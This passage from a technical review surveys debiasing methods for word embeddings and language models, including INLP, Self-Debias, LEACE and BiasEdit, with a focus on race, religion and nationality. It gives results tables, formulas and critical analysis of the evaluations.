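*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) makes the best-known objection to this family of methods, arguing that deleting a direction hides bias without removing it. Its evidence concerns gender. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters by position alone. The clusters matched the words' original bias 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% of the time after hard debiasing.

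They then trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.3% before debiasing and 88.9% afterwards, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This happens because deleting one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and the group remains recognisable. A program that screens job applications could learn to mark down such words even if its data contained no gendered ones. The same could happen with race, where surnames, neighbourhoods and colleges can stand in for the name of a racial group.

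Manzini and colleagues checked whether their larger subspaces solved the problem, and reported figures for religion. For each occupation, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours were biased towards a given religion. They then correlated these counts with the occupations' original biases. A correlation near 1 means that an occupation's original bias can still be predicted from its neighbours.

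| Group word | Original vectors | 1 direction removed | 2 directions removed | 3 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "muslim" | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.712 |
| "christian" | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| "jew" | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.736 |

Removing one direction slightly increased the correlation for "jew", while removing two reduced it for all three words. Removing a third brought no further improvement, as one would expect if the differences between three religions lie mostly in a plane. But most of the correlation remained in every setting. A larger subspace covers groups that a single direction misses, but the words' nearest neighbours stay mostly the same. Later methods, such as iterative nullspace projection, keep removing directions until a simple classifier can no longer recover the attribute.

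Schröder and colleagues doubt that the clusters prove as much as Gonen and Goldberg say. The debiasing may have been incomplete, or the clusters may reflect something else, such as types of occupation that happen to line up with gender. This is a fair defence of cosine measures, because persistent clusters do not show that those measures give wrong results for what they measure. But if a program that uses the vectors can reconstruct a group from the positions of its words, it can still treat that group differently, whatever caused the clusters.

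Tests on a practical task support the pessimists. Cheng and colleagues used their debiased vectors in a program that detects toxic comments and compared its error rates on comments mentioning different groups. The total gap in error rates for race was 0.64 with the original vectors. The five debiasing methods changed it by −0.01 to +0.04, so none helped noticeably and some made it slightly worse.

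### Work since 2025

Researchers still work on static embeddings, which take little compute to run. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) delete two directions of judgement, warmth (as in "genuine" against "fake") and competence (as in "able" against "unable"), rather than looking for directions between groups. Social psychologists use warmth and competence to describe stereotypes of any group, so the method doesn't need a new subspace for every attribute. Kocadag and colleagues applied it to more than 1,600 combinations of a gender word and a race word.

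Kocadag and colleagues' main measure compares how the combinations rank in closeness to warmth and competence words before and after debiasing. The rank correlation was above 0.99 for every method and embedding, which they count as a success because the vectors kept their structure. The result can equally be read as a warning that the order of the stereotypes survived, since the identities closest to "friendly" and "intelligent" before debiasing may still be the closest afterwards.

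Racial and religious bias has also remained difficult to remove outside static embeddings. *GRADIEND* (2025) tested a range of debiasing methods on models including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and found race and religion "substantially harder" to debias than gender. No method produced a statistically significant improvement on SEAT for either. On race, the original models ranked better on average than any of the debiased ones.

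## Five debiasing techniques tested on race in BERT and GPT-2

Unlike static embeddings, which researchers can correct once and store, BERT and GPT-2 compute new vectors for every sentence, so a debiasing method has to change the model's training, the vectors it computes or the probabilities it gives to words. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five such methods on the same benchmarks for gender, race and religion. The survey used the base version of BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. All four models are long out of date, but later papers still reuse the survey's word lists and versions of the methods.

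### Further training: swapped words and dropout

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) finds words associated with one group in a corpus, swaps them for another group's words, and adds the altered sentences to the originals. A sentence about a doctor and "his" syringe is copied with "her", and "church" may become "mosque". If every context appears equally often with every group, the model should be less likely to learn to link a group with a trait. Meade and colleagues trained each model further on a tenth of English Wikipedia, augmented in this way.

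Swapping is harder with three groups than with two. If a program replaced each racial word at random, the same group could become Asian in one half of a sentence and White in the other, or two contrasted groups could become the same one. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoid this by reassigning the groups once for the whole sentence. With three groups, a sentence that mentions one group has two possible rewrites, and a sentence that mentions two has five. Their program picks two rewrites per sentence.

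Dropout sets a random share of a model's activations to zero at each training step, a standard way to stop the model from memorising its data. Webster and colleagues reported in 2020 that more dropout than usual reduced gender bias. They suggested that dropout disrupts attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to each other, and so weakens unwanted associations. Meade and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia with raised dropout, which for BERT meant 20% of hidden activations and 15% of attention weights. The method needs no word list and does not target any particular attribute.

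### Removing directions: SentenceDebias

*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) extended hard debiasing from words to sentences. The original work covered gender and religion, and Meade and colleagues adapted it to race. The method has three steps:

1. Collect sentences from a corpus that contain group words, and swap those words to make versions that differ only in the group.
2. Run all the versions through the model and use principal component analysis to find the main directions along which they differ.
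3. Subtract from every sentence vector the part that lies in those directions, as hard debiasing does for neutral words.

Using many natural sentences matters because the vector for "black" depends on its context. A direction computed from a few templates, such as "This is a black person", may not match the one the model uses elsewhere.

### Removing directions: iterative nullspace projection

SentenceDebias assumes that the main differences between swapped sentences are the right directions to remove. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), instead trains a classifier to find these directions. The aim is to produce vectors from which no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than by always guessing the most common group.

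A linear classifier multiplies a vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ and uses the resulting scores to choose a group. The nullspace of $W$ contains every vector for which all the scores are zero:

$$N(W)=\{x : Wx=0\}$$

Projecting $x$ onto this space removes exactly the part that the classifier used. If $W$ consists of a single row $w$, the projection is

$$P=I-\frac{w^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

For example, with $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the vector (1, 0) has a score of 0.6. Its projection is (0.64, −0.48), which has a score of 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.

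One projection is rarely enough, because other directions also carry some information about the attribute. INLP therefore trains a new classifier $W_1$ on the projected vectors, projects again, and continues:

$$P=P_{N(W_m)}\cdots P_{N(W_1)}\,P_{N(W_0)}$$

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new classifier's directions are at right angles to those already removed, so a later round cannot bring back what an earlier one deleted. This problem did occur when Cheng and colleagues removed separate attributes one after another.

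In GloVe, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "she" minus "he", lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network, which can use nonlinear patterns, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran an early test on race, using dialect as a proxy. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones in African American English and Standard American English. They measured the gap between the two dialects in how often the program recognised a tweet's sentiment correctly. When both dialects were equally common among the happy and the sad tweets, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, the gap fell from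 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67. In the second case, removing dialect was bound to reduce accuracy because dialect helped predict the label.

To use INLP on BERT, Meade and colleagues labelled Wikipedia sentences by the group words they contained and trained 80 classifiers in succession. They used only 10 for GPT-2 because the model became unstable with more.

### Lowering the probability of prejudiced words: Self-Debias

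Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, use a model's own knowledge of what prejudice looks like. Their method first encourages the model to be prejudiced, by placing before the text a statement that what follows discriminates against people because of their race or colour. It then compares the probability of each possible next word $w$ with and without this prompt:

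$$\Delta(w)=p(w\mid \text{text})-p(w\mid \text{prompt and text})$$

A negative value means that the prompt made the word more likely, which marks the word as suspect. The method multiplies the original probability by a factor $\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\tilde p(w)\propto \alpha(\Delta(w))\;p(w\mid\text{text}),\qquad \alpha(\Delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Delta\ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta} & \text{if }\Delta<0\end{cases}$$

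Suppose a word has a probability of 0.04 normally and 0.10 after the prompt, so Δ is −0.06. With λ = 50, the factor is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the word's probability drops to about 0.002 before rescaling. With λ = 10, it drops only to about 0.022.

Schick and colleagues give three reasons for not asking the model directly for text that is not racist. Models of that time handled negation badly. The indirect method also makes it easy to work against several biases at once. Most importantly, it interferes less with the text, because stating that a text is not racist suggests that the text has something to do with racism.

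Schick and colleagues tested the method on CrowS-Pairs. The race score fell from 58.1 to 54.5 in base BERT and from 64.2 to 52.3 in large RoBERTa. The nationality score fell from 62.9 to 53.5 in base BERT but barely changed in RoBERTa (66.7 to 66.0). They suspect that RoBERTa improved most overall because it was trained on more prejudiced text and so could detect prejudice better, but they did not test this.

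Self-Debias does not change the model's weights or activations, so it cannot be evaluated with SEAT, which measures sentence vectors. For the same reason, it has no effect on programs that take BERT's vectors as input.

### Results for race and gender

The SEAT figures below are average absolute effect sizes over six gender tests and seven race tests, so the ideal score is 0. The ideal score on the other two benchmarks is 50.

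| Model | SEAT, gender | SEAT, race | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 0.620 | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.03 | 57.25 | 62.33 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 0.569 | 59.61 | 56.73 | 56.11 | 56.70 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 0.554 | 60.66 | 57.07 | 55.34 | 59.03 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 0.612 | 59.37 | 57.78 | 52.29 | 62.72 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 0.639 | 57.25 | 57.29 | 51.15 | 67.96 |
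| Self-Debias | – | – | 59.34 | 54.30 | 52.29 | 56.70 |
| **GPT-2** | 0.113 | 0.448 | 62.65 | 58.90 | 56.87 | 59.69 |
| CDA | 0.480 | 0.139 | 64.02 | 57.31 | 56.87 | 60.66 |
| Dropout | 0.476 | 0.162 | 63.35 | 57.50 | 57.63 | 60.47 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 0.421 | 56.05 | 56.43 | 56.11 | 55.43 |
| INLP | 0.119 | 0.447 | 60.17 | 58.96 | 53.44 | 59.69 |
| Self-Debias | – | – | 60.84 | 57.33 | 56.11 | 53.29 |

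The contrast between gender and race is clearest with INLP. In BERT, it was the best method for gender on all three benchmarks, cutting the SEAT effect by two thirds, but it made all three race scores slightly or considerably worse. In RoBERTa, however, it lowered the StereoSet race score from 61.67 to 58.26, the largest drop of the five methods, with no loss in language modelling.

Self-Debias was the only method that clearly lowered BERT's race score on StereoSet, by 2.73 points, and the only one that improved race scores on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in all four models. Meade and colleagues judged it the strongest of the five. It has an advantage on these benchmarks because they compare word probabilities, which Self-Debias adjusts directly.

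CDA reduced GPT-2's SEAT effect for race from 0.448 to 0.139, but it lowered the StereoSet score by only 1.59 points and raised the CrowS-Pairs score. Evidently, a large change in the model's vectors did not much change which sentences it preferred. The drop on StereoSet is probably real, since three training runs with different random seeds averaged 57.51 with a standard deviation of 0.17.

The swapped words probably did not cause these changes. Dropout, which swaps no words, moved GPT-2's scores almost as far and in the same direction in nearly every column, including the rise in the SEAT effect for gender. After CDA, GPT-2 also had the same language modelling score, 90.36, whether the swapped words concerned gender, race or religion. Both methods involve extra training on Wikipedia, which may explain most of the effect. The survey does not include results for a model given that training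 with ordinary dropout and no swaps, which would settle the question.

The CrowS-Pairs scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. Meade and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words that differ between the sentences in each pair, whereas Nangia and colleagues had used the words that the sentences share. BERT's race score is 62.33 by the newer method and 58.1 by the original. Half of the changes that debiasing made to the race scores in the table are smaller than this difference of about 4 points.

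The results for religion were just as uneven. All four methods that SEAT can assess reduced BERT's effect size, with CDA lowering it from 0.492 to 0.339. SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score from 62.86 to 35.24, turning a preference for stereotypes into a stronger preference against them. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs on religion, so the exact size of that change is not very reliable.

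### The cost to language modelling

In ALBERT, dropout improved the StereoSet race score from 57.51 to 51.98, the best StereoSet result in the survey, but lowered the language modelling score from 89.77 to 77.05. Combining the two scores with Nadeem and colleagues' ICAT formula gives 76.3 before debiasing and 74.0 after dropout. CDA also lowered ALBERT's combined score, to 74.1.

Debiasing for race never lowered the language modelling score of BERT or GPT-2 by more than 1.5 points. By the same formula, Self-Debias raised BERT's score from 72.3 to 77.0, and SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's from 74.8 to 79.6.

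Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, worsened more. Meade and colleagues report it only for models debiased for gender, where SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5. Xie and Lukasiewicz later measured it for models debiased for race. SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's perplexity from 32.7 to 37.8, and Self-Debias raised it to 34.9. Self-Debias had a larger effect on BERT, whose equivalent score rose from 4.9 to 6.2.

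Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. Debiasing changed BERT's average score of 77.7 by between −1.5 and +0.1 points, and GPT-2's average of 73.0 by between −0.4 and +1.2. They suggest that fine-tuning lets the model relearn whatever debiasing removed. If so, it might also relearn the bias, but they did not test that. They ran no such tasks on the models debiased for race.

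### Why race was harder

The most obvious difference is in the word lists, which CDA, SentenceDebias and INLP all depend on. The gender list has 57 pairs, from "he" and "she" to "spokesmen" and "spokeswomen". The race list has only six triples, made from ten different words. Three triples name groups of people, combining "asian" with "black" and "caucasian", "african" and "caucasian", or "black" and "white". The other three name continents or countries, combining Africa with America and Asia, America and China, or Europe and Asia. Swapping these place names can turn a true sentence about the rivers of Africa into a false one about the rivers of America, without touching any racial stereotype. Wikipedia also uses "black" and "white" for paint, chess pieces and the White House. INLP counts all such sentences as mentions of a racial group, so its classifiers may find directions for colour and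 geography.

Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that short and ambiguous word lists explain the weak results for race and religion. This is a conjecture, because neither they nor Meade and colleagues repeated the experiments with a better list. The religion list allows a rough check, since it also has six triples but words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi" are much less ambiguous. If ambiguity were the main obstacle, the methods should have worked better on religion than on race. On StereoSet, this held for BERT, where four of the five methods improved the model on religion and two on race, but not for GPT-2, where two improved it on religion and four on race.

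The individual SEAT tests provide more direct evidence. Three of the seven race tests compare European American and African American names, but the race list contains no names. After INLP, BERT's effect sizes on these three tests rose from 0.778 to 0.799, from 0.901 to 0.976 and from 0.887 to 1.039. On two variants that replace the names with words for the groups, the effect sizes fell from 0.469 to 0.370 and from 0.539 to 0.432. INLP therefore reduced the effects slightly for the kind of word it had trained on, but not for names.

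The gender list has no personal names either, yet INLP cut the effect on a test of male and female names from 0.931 to 0.317. A direction learned from "he" and "she" apparently also covers "John" and "Amy", whereas one learned from "black" and "caucasian" does not cover "Jamel" and "Katie". The cause is unknown, but it may be that English text often has "he" or "she" near a person's name and seldom has a racial term there.

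The mismatch between methods and benchmarks may also contribute. Most of StereoSet's race items concern countries and their people, so a method built on the words "black", "caucasian" and "asian" is tested on items about Sudan and Norway. No experiment in the survey separates this explanation from the others. The good results of Self-Debias are consistent with all of them, because it needs only a description of the bias, not a list of groups.

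### Erasing an attribute in one step: LEACE

INLP's many rounds were unnecessary for its stated goal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between group averages. In its experiments, the single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at predicting group membership if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so if these vectors are identical, the average scores are too. Individual scores still vary, but the proof shows that this variation cannot reduce the classifier's expected error under any of the usual (convex) loss functions.

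Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

$W$ is a matrix that rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. This $W$ is not the classifier matrix in INLP. $P$ projects onto the directions in the rescaled space that correlate with the attribute. The formula finds the part of $x$ that predicts the group, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it.

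With $k$ groups, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ directions, so at most two for three racial groups. To remove the distinction between 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 and still had not removed it completely. Because LEACE does so little damage, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model, whereas applying INLP to several layers makes the output gibberish.

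*LEACE* reports a fairness test for gender but no results for race. A classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's vectors of their short biographies, and bias was measured as the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier was correct. LEACE cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the classifier was allowed to adjust to the new vectors, the gap rose back to 0.158. Applying LEACE to race would require labelling texts by group, which raises the same problem of finding good signals for race.

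Even a perfect result by this standard can leave information behind. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that an attribute may be undetectable in a whole dataset but detectable among the nurses in it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a binary attribute is associated with a binary task label, and the vectors keep some linear information about the label, the attribute cannot be hidden from linear classifiers both in the whole dataset and within each label. In tests on four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, information about the erased attribute persisted within labels in every model. The tests did not include language models, but the proof applies to any vectors. If race correlates with occupation in a set of CVs, erasing race overall can leave it detectable among applicants with the same occupation.

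### Small modules trained for debiasing

Retraining a whole model on swapped text is expensive, so Xie and Lukasiewicz froze the original weights of BERT and GPT-2 and trained only small additions. They compared three kinds:

- Prompt tuning places trainable vectors before the input text.
- Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the attention mechanism at every layer.
- Adapter tuning inserts a small network into each layer, which compresses the activations, expands them again and adds the result to the original.

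Adapters worked best for gender. They lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 57.25 to 51.68 and its StereoSet score from 60.28 to 56.04, using fewer than 0.3% as many weights as the full model.

Modules of this size were too small to debias the models for race, so Xie and Lukasiewicz widened the adapters' narrow middle layer from 16 dimensions to 192 for BERT and 384 for GPT-2. The table gives their race results, averaged over five runs.

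| Training on swapped text | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.03 | 62.33 | 58.90 | 59.69 |
| Whole model | 57.67 | 57.65 | 56.68 | 60.04 |
| Prefix tuning | 56.95 | 57.44 | 57.53 | 59.61 |
| Prompt tuning | 58.17 | 58.25 | 57.72 | 58.76 |
| Adapter tuning | 59.10 | 57.20 | 57.77 | 61.28 |

No version significantly reduced BERT's race score on StereoSet, and adapters raised it by two points. BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores fell significantly, but the runs with adapters had a standard deviation of 4.16, so a single run could have shown almost no improvement or a near-perfect score. The small modules' limited capacity probably doesn't explain why racial bias is hard to reduce, because neither larger modules nor full retraining solved the problem.

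### Editing the weights: BiasEdit

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a technique developed to correct outdated facts in language models. It trains small "editor" networks to change a few of the model's weights, usually in its last two or three layers. For each sentence pair, the program calculates the direction each weight would have to move to reduce the bias. The editor uses these directions to calculate the change that is added to each weight.

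Two goals guide the editors' training. The debiasing loss penalises any difference between the probabilities of the stereotyped sentence *s* and the anti-stereotyped sentence *a*. The retention loss penalises changes in the probability of a meaningless sentence *m*, which should stay as unlikely as before:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_a)+\mathrm{KL}(P_a\,\|\,P_s)}_{\text{debiasing}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_m^{\text{before}}\,\|\,P_m^{\text{after}})}_{\text{retention}}$$

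The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Without the retention loss, GPT-2 medium's language modelling score on race items fell by 60 points instead of 5.

Xu and colleagues trained one set of editors for gender, race and religion together, and reran three of the older methods on newer models. The table gives StereoSet race scores, with the change in the language modelling score in brackets.

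| Model | Before | SentenceDebias | INLP | Self-Debias | BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 61.63 | 58.97 (+1.52) | 60.00 (−1.49) | 57.29 (−4.12) | 56.34 (−5.12) |
| Gemma-2b | 64.21 | 63.87 (−0.31) | 62.96 (−0.30) | 58.29 (−30.39) | 55.86 (−4.35) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.97 | 64.54 (+0.62) | 65.23 (−0.15) | 50.54 (−29.17) | 51.46 (−8.59) |
| Llama3-8B | 65.01 | 64.97 (−1.14) | 65.22 (−0.09) | 60.88 (−2.54) | 53.51 (−11.77) |

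SentenceDebias and INLP barely reduced racial bias in the three newer models. Self-Debias, which did best in the earlier survey, no longer looks reliable. It brought Mistral's stereotype score to 50.54, close to the ideal of 50, but the model's language modelling score fell by 29 points and its ICAT fell from 62.9 to 59.9. BiasEdit raised Mistral's ICAT to 78.8 and Llama3's from 64.7 to 75.0.

Xu and colleagues describe the harm to language modelling as little or none, which is hard to reconcile with Llama3's loss of nearly 12 points. The losses were smaller on general tests. Llama3's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and by less than 2 points on two other tests.

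The evaluation also favours BiasEdit. Its editors trained on StereoSet sentences, and for the final test they calculated new edits from batches of the test items. The older methods had no such access. To check whether the effect extended to new wording, Xu and colleagues replaced the trait words with synonyms. The synonyms alone lowered Llama3's race score from 65.01 to 58.79, and editing lowered it further to 53.51, so more than half of the total drop could come from the change of vocabulary. Xu and colleagues did not test BiasEdit on text that the models generate.

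## Nationality in BERT and GPT-2

Two experiments on BERT and GPT-2 dealt with nationality without pairing countries. One measured how much a model's predictions vary from country to country, and the other compared the tone of stories about different peoples. Researchers have since tested chatbots for the same biases.

### Countries that BERT linked to "enemy"

*Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (Ahn and Oh, 2021) examined separate versions of BERT for English, German, Spanish, Korean, Turkish and Chinese. Ahn and Oh gave each model sentences such as "A person from … is an enemy", with the country left blank, and recorded how strongly it predicted each of 30 countries. They also replaced "enemy" with 69 other social positions. Most were occupations, such as nurse or welder, but the list included "refugee", "spy" and "war criminal". They used up to ten sentence patterns with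 the same meaning, and professional translators corrected machine translations of all the material.

The English model linked "enemy" most strongly to America, Iraq and Syria, and the German model to America, Vietnam and Iraq. The Korean model linked it most strongly to Japan, by a wide margin, followed by Israel and Vietnam. The Turkish model linked it to China, and the Chinese model to Turkey. Ahn and Oh connect these results with history, such as Japan's rule over Korea and the hostility between Western countries and Iraq. This is plausible, though they did not trace the associations back to the training text. Other stereotypes were shared between languages. Somalia, for example, came first for "pirates" in four of the six languages.

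Such associations can affect decisions. When Ahn and Oh used an English BERT to detect toxic comments, it wrongly flagged 12.9% of the harmless comments that mentioned Afghanistan and 10.3% of those that mentioned Iraq, but only 1.7% of those that mentioned Italy. In the training data, people had labelled 6.5% of comments mentioning Afghanistan as toxic, compared with 2.0% of those mentioning Italy.

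### The Categorical Bias score

The raw probability of a country mostly reflects how often people write about it. Ahn and Oh therefore divide it by the probability the model gives the same country when the social position is blank too. For a country $n$ and a position $a$, the normalised probability is

$$P'_n=\frac{p(n\mid \text{sentence with } a)}{p(n\mid \text{same sentence with } a \text{ blank})}$$

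A ratio of 2 means that the word "enemy" makes the country twice as likely. If the model seldom mentions a country in any context, the numerator and denominator are both low, so the ratio does not count that rarity as bias. In Korean, Japan accounted for 31% of the total over all 30 countries, whereas no country accounted for more than 9% in English.

The Categorical Bias (CB) score is the variance of the logarithm of these ratios across the countries $N$, averaged over the sentence patterns $T$ and the positions $A$:

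$$\mathrm{CB}=\frac{1}{|T|\,|A|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{a\in A}\operatorname{Var}_{n\in N}\big(\log P'_n\big)$$

Suppose three countries have ratios of 2, 1 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are 0.69, 0 and −0.69, which average 0. The variance is (0.48 + 0 + 0.48) / 3, or about 0.32. If all the ratios were 2, the score would be 0, because the position would make every country more likely to the same degree.

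The score has no direction, so a link between a country and "dentist" counts as much as one with "enemy", and a strong negative link counts as much as a positive one. It also treats any departure from uniformity as bias, including a link between Somalia and piracy that may come from news reports of actual piracy.

### A multilingual model and a rotated one

Ahn and Oh tried two remedies. The first was to replace each model with multilingual BERT, a single model trained on text in many languages. They reasoned that the countries disparaged differ from language to language, so the prejudices might partly cancel out.

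The second remedy was to align a model with English BERT, which had the lowest CB score. It has three steps:

1. Find matching words in translated sentences. Collect their vectors from the original model in a matrix $X$ and their vectors from English BERT in a matrix $Y$.
2. Find the rotation or reflection $W$ that brings the first set closest to the second.
3. Freeze the model and $W$, and retrain only the final layers, which turn vectors into word predictions, on text in the original language. These layers need retraining because they had learned to read unrotated vectors.

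The second step is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$W^*=\arg\min_{W}\lVert WX-Y\rVert^2=UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where } YX^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The right-hand equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch ($\Sigma$) and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives the best rotation. For example, if two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in Korean and their translations have (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in English, $W$ is a quarter turn.

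A rotation preserves all distances and angles between the model's own vectors, so it removes no information, unlike the projections used against racial bias. The retrained layers could in principle learn to undo it. If alignment lowers the CB score, the cause must be how those layers learn from the rotated vectors.

### Successes and failures in five languages

The table gives CB scores, so lower is better. For comparison, Ahn and Oh also tried CDA with swapped country names, and alignment with a random matrix in place of $W$.

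| Model | German | Spanish | Korean | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.846 | 12.370 | 15.293 | 8.326 | 65.412 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 5.604 | 10.604 | 6.995 | 3.742 | 44.423 |
| BERT with CDA | 4.831 | 2.271 | 7.458 | 3.847 | 40.955 |
| BERT, random alignment | 4.476 | 10.063 | 6.087 | 3.446 | 43.368 |
| BERT, true alignment | 3.990 | 9.890 | 5.616 | 2.984 | 43.686 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.899 | 0.977 | 392.889 | 10.635 | 208.285 |
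| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 0.696 | 0.958 | 261.238 | 3.051 | 21.715 |

The multilingual model cut the German score from 5.846 to 0.899 and the Spanish score by even more, but it raised the Korean score from 15.293 to 392.889. Ahn and Oh attribute the failures to a shortage of training text, since the Korean and Turkish Wikipedias are about 3% as large as the English one. This does not explain the Chinese result, because Chinese text is plentiful.

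There is also little sign that prejudices from different languages cancelled out. Ahn and Oh measured how far the country rankings of two languages diverged, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The divergence between English and Korean was 0.382 with a separate model for each language and 0.366 within the multilingual model, so the multilingual model's associations still differed greatly between the two languages.

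Alignment lowered the score in every language, but mostly for reasons other than the match with English. In Korean, the score fell from 15.293 to 5.616. Fine-tuning alone accounted for 86% of that drop, the random matrix for another 9%, and the true alignment for only the last 5%. In Chinese, the random matrix did slightly better than the true one. CDA beat alignment in Chinese and, by a wide margin, in Spanish. The fine-tuning text, which varied by language and included parliamentary debates, film reviews and subtitles, probably mattered more than the alignment itself.

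Ahn and Oh report that alignment did not harm the models' performance at finding names in text. They compared aligned and unaligned models, both with frozen weights, and the scores differed by less than one point. But freezing the weights lowered performance by 12 to 28 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, so few people would use either version. Ahn and Oh also warn that bias can shift to a new target even when the bias score falls. After alignment, the Korean model's strongest association with "enemy" moved from Japan to another country.

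### Country names in several pieces

Some of the scores are too large to reflect prejudice alone. A CB score of 392.889 means that the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of about 19.8, so the ratios typically differ from their average by a factor of about 400 million. For English BERT, which scores 0.807, the factor is about 2.5.

The likeliest cause is the way BERT splits rare words into pieces. For a name with $W$ pieces, Ahn and Oh put $W$ blanks in the sentence and multiplied the probabilities of the pieces. The logarithm of the ratio then becomes a sum:

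$$\log P'_n=\sum_{i=1}^{W}\log\frac{p_i(\text{with } a)}{p_i(\text{with } a \text{ blank})}$$

If "enemy" doubles the probability of every piece, a country with a one-piece name gets a ratio of 2 and a country with a four-piece name gets 16. The difference comes only from the number of pieces in each name. Filling all the blanks at once makes this worse. The ending "istan" is almost certain after "Afghan", but when both pieces are hidden, the model predicts each without the other, so multiplying their probabilities counts the same uncertainty twice.

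A check by Ahn and Oh fits this explanation. Adding North Korea, Pakistan, Romania, Switzerland and Morocco to the 30 countries tripled the Spanish score, from 10.604 to 33.212. Adding five insults and other negative words to the 70 positions left it almost unchanged, at 10.270. Five new countries are unlikely to have tripled the model's prejudice, but a few long names could easily have tripled the score. This is an inference, because Ahn and Oh do not report how many pieces each name had. Recalculating the scores using only one-piece names would test it.

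Comparisons between models that split words the same way, such as the fine-tuned and aligned versions of Korean BERT, are less prone to the problem. Multilingual BERT has a different vocabulary, so its failure in Korean and its success in German are both uncertain.

### GPT-2's stories about 193 nationalities

In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) scored stories written by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening "The French people are", and the same for 192 other nationalities, and had it write 100 stories of up to 500 words for each. As a control, they had it write another 100 stories beginning "The people are". They then rated the sentiment of each story from −1 to +1 using VADER, a program that looks words up in a list compiled by people.

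The table shows some of the countries with the highest and lowest averages. For comparison, Venkit and colleagues rated 50 English-language news articles from or about each country. The last column gives the sentiment after the debiasing described below.

| Country | GPT-2 | News articles | GPT-2 after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.375 | 0.501 | 0.672 |
| Finland | 0.358 | 0.605 | 0.524 |
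| United Kingdom | 0.287 | 0.102 | 0.572 |
| Libya | −0.701 | 0.076 | −0.055 |
| Tunisia | −0.722 | 0.063 | 0.199 |
| South Sudan | −0.728 | 0.169 | 0.170 |

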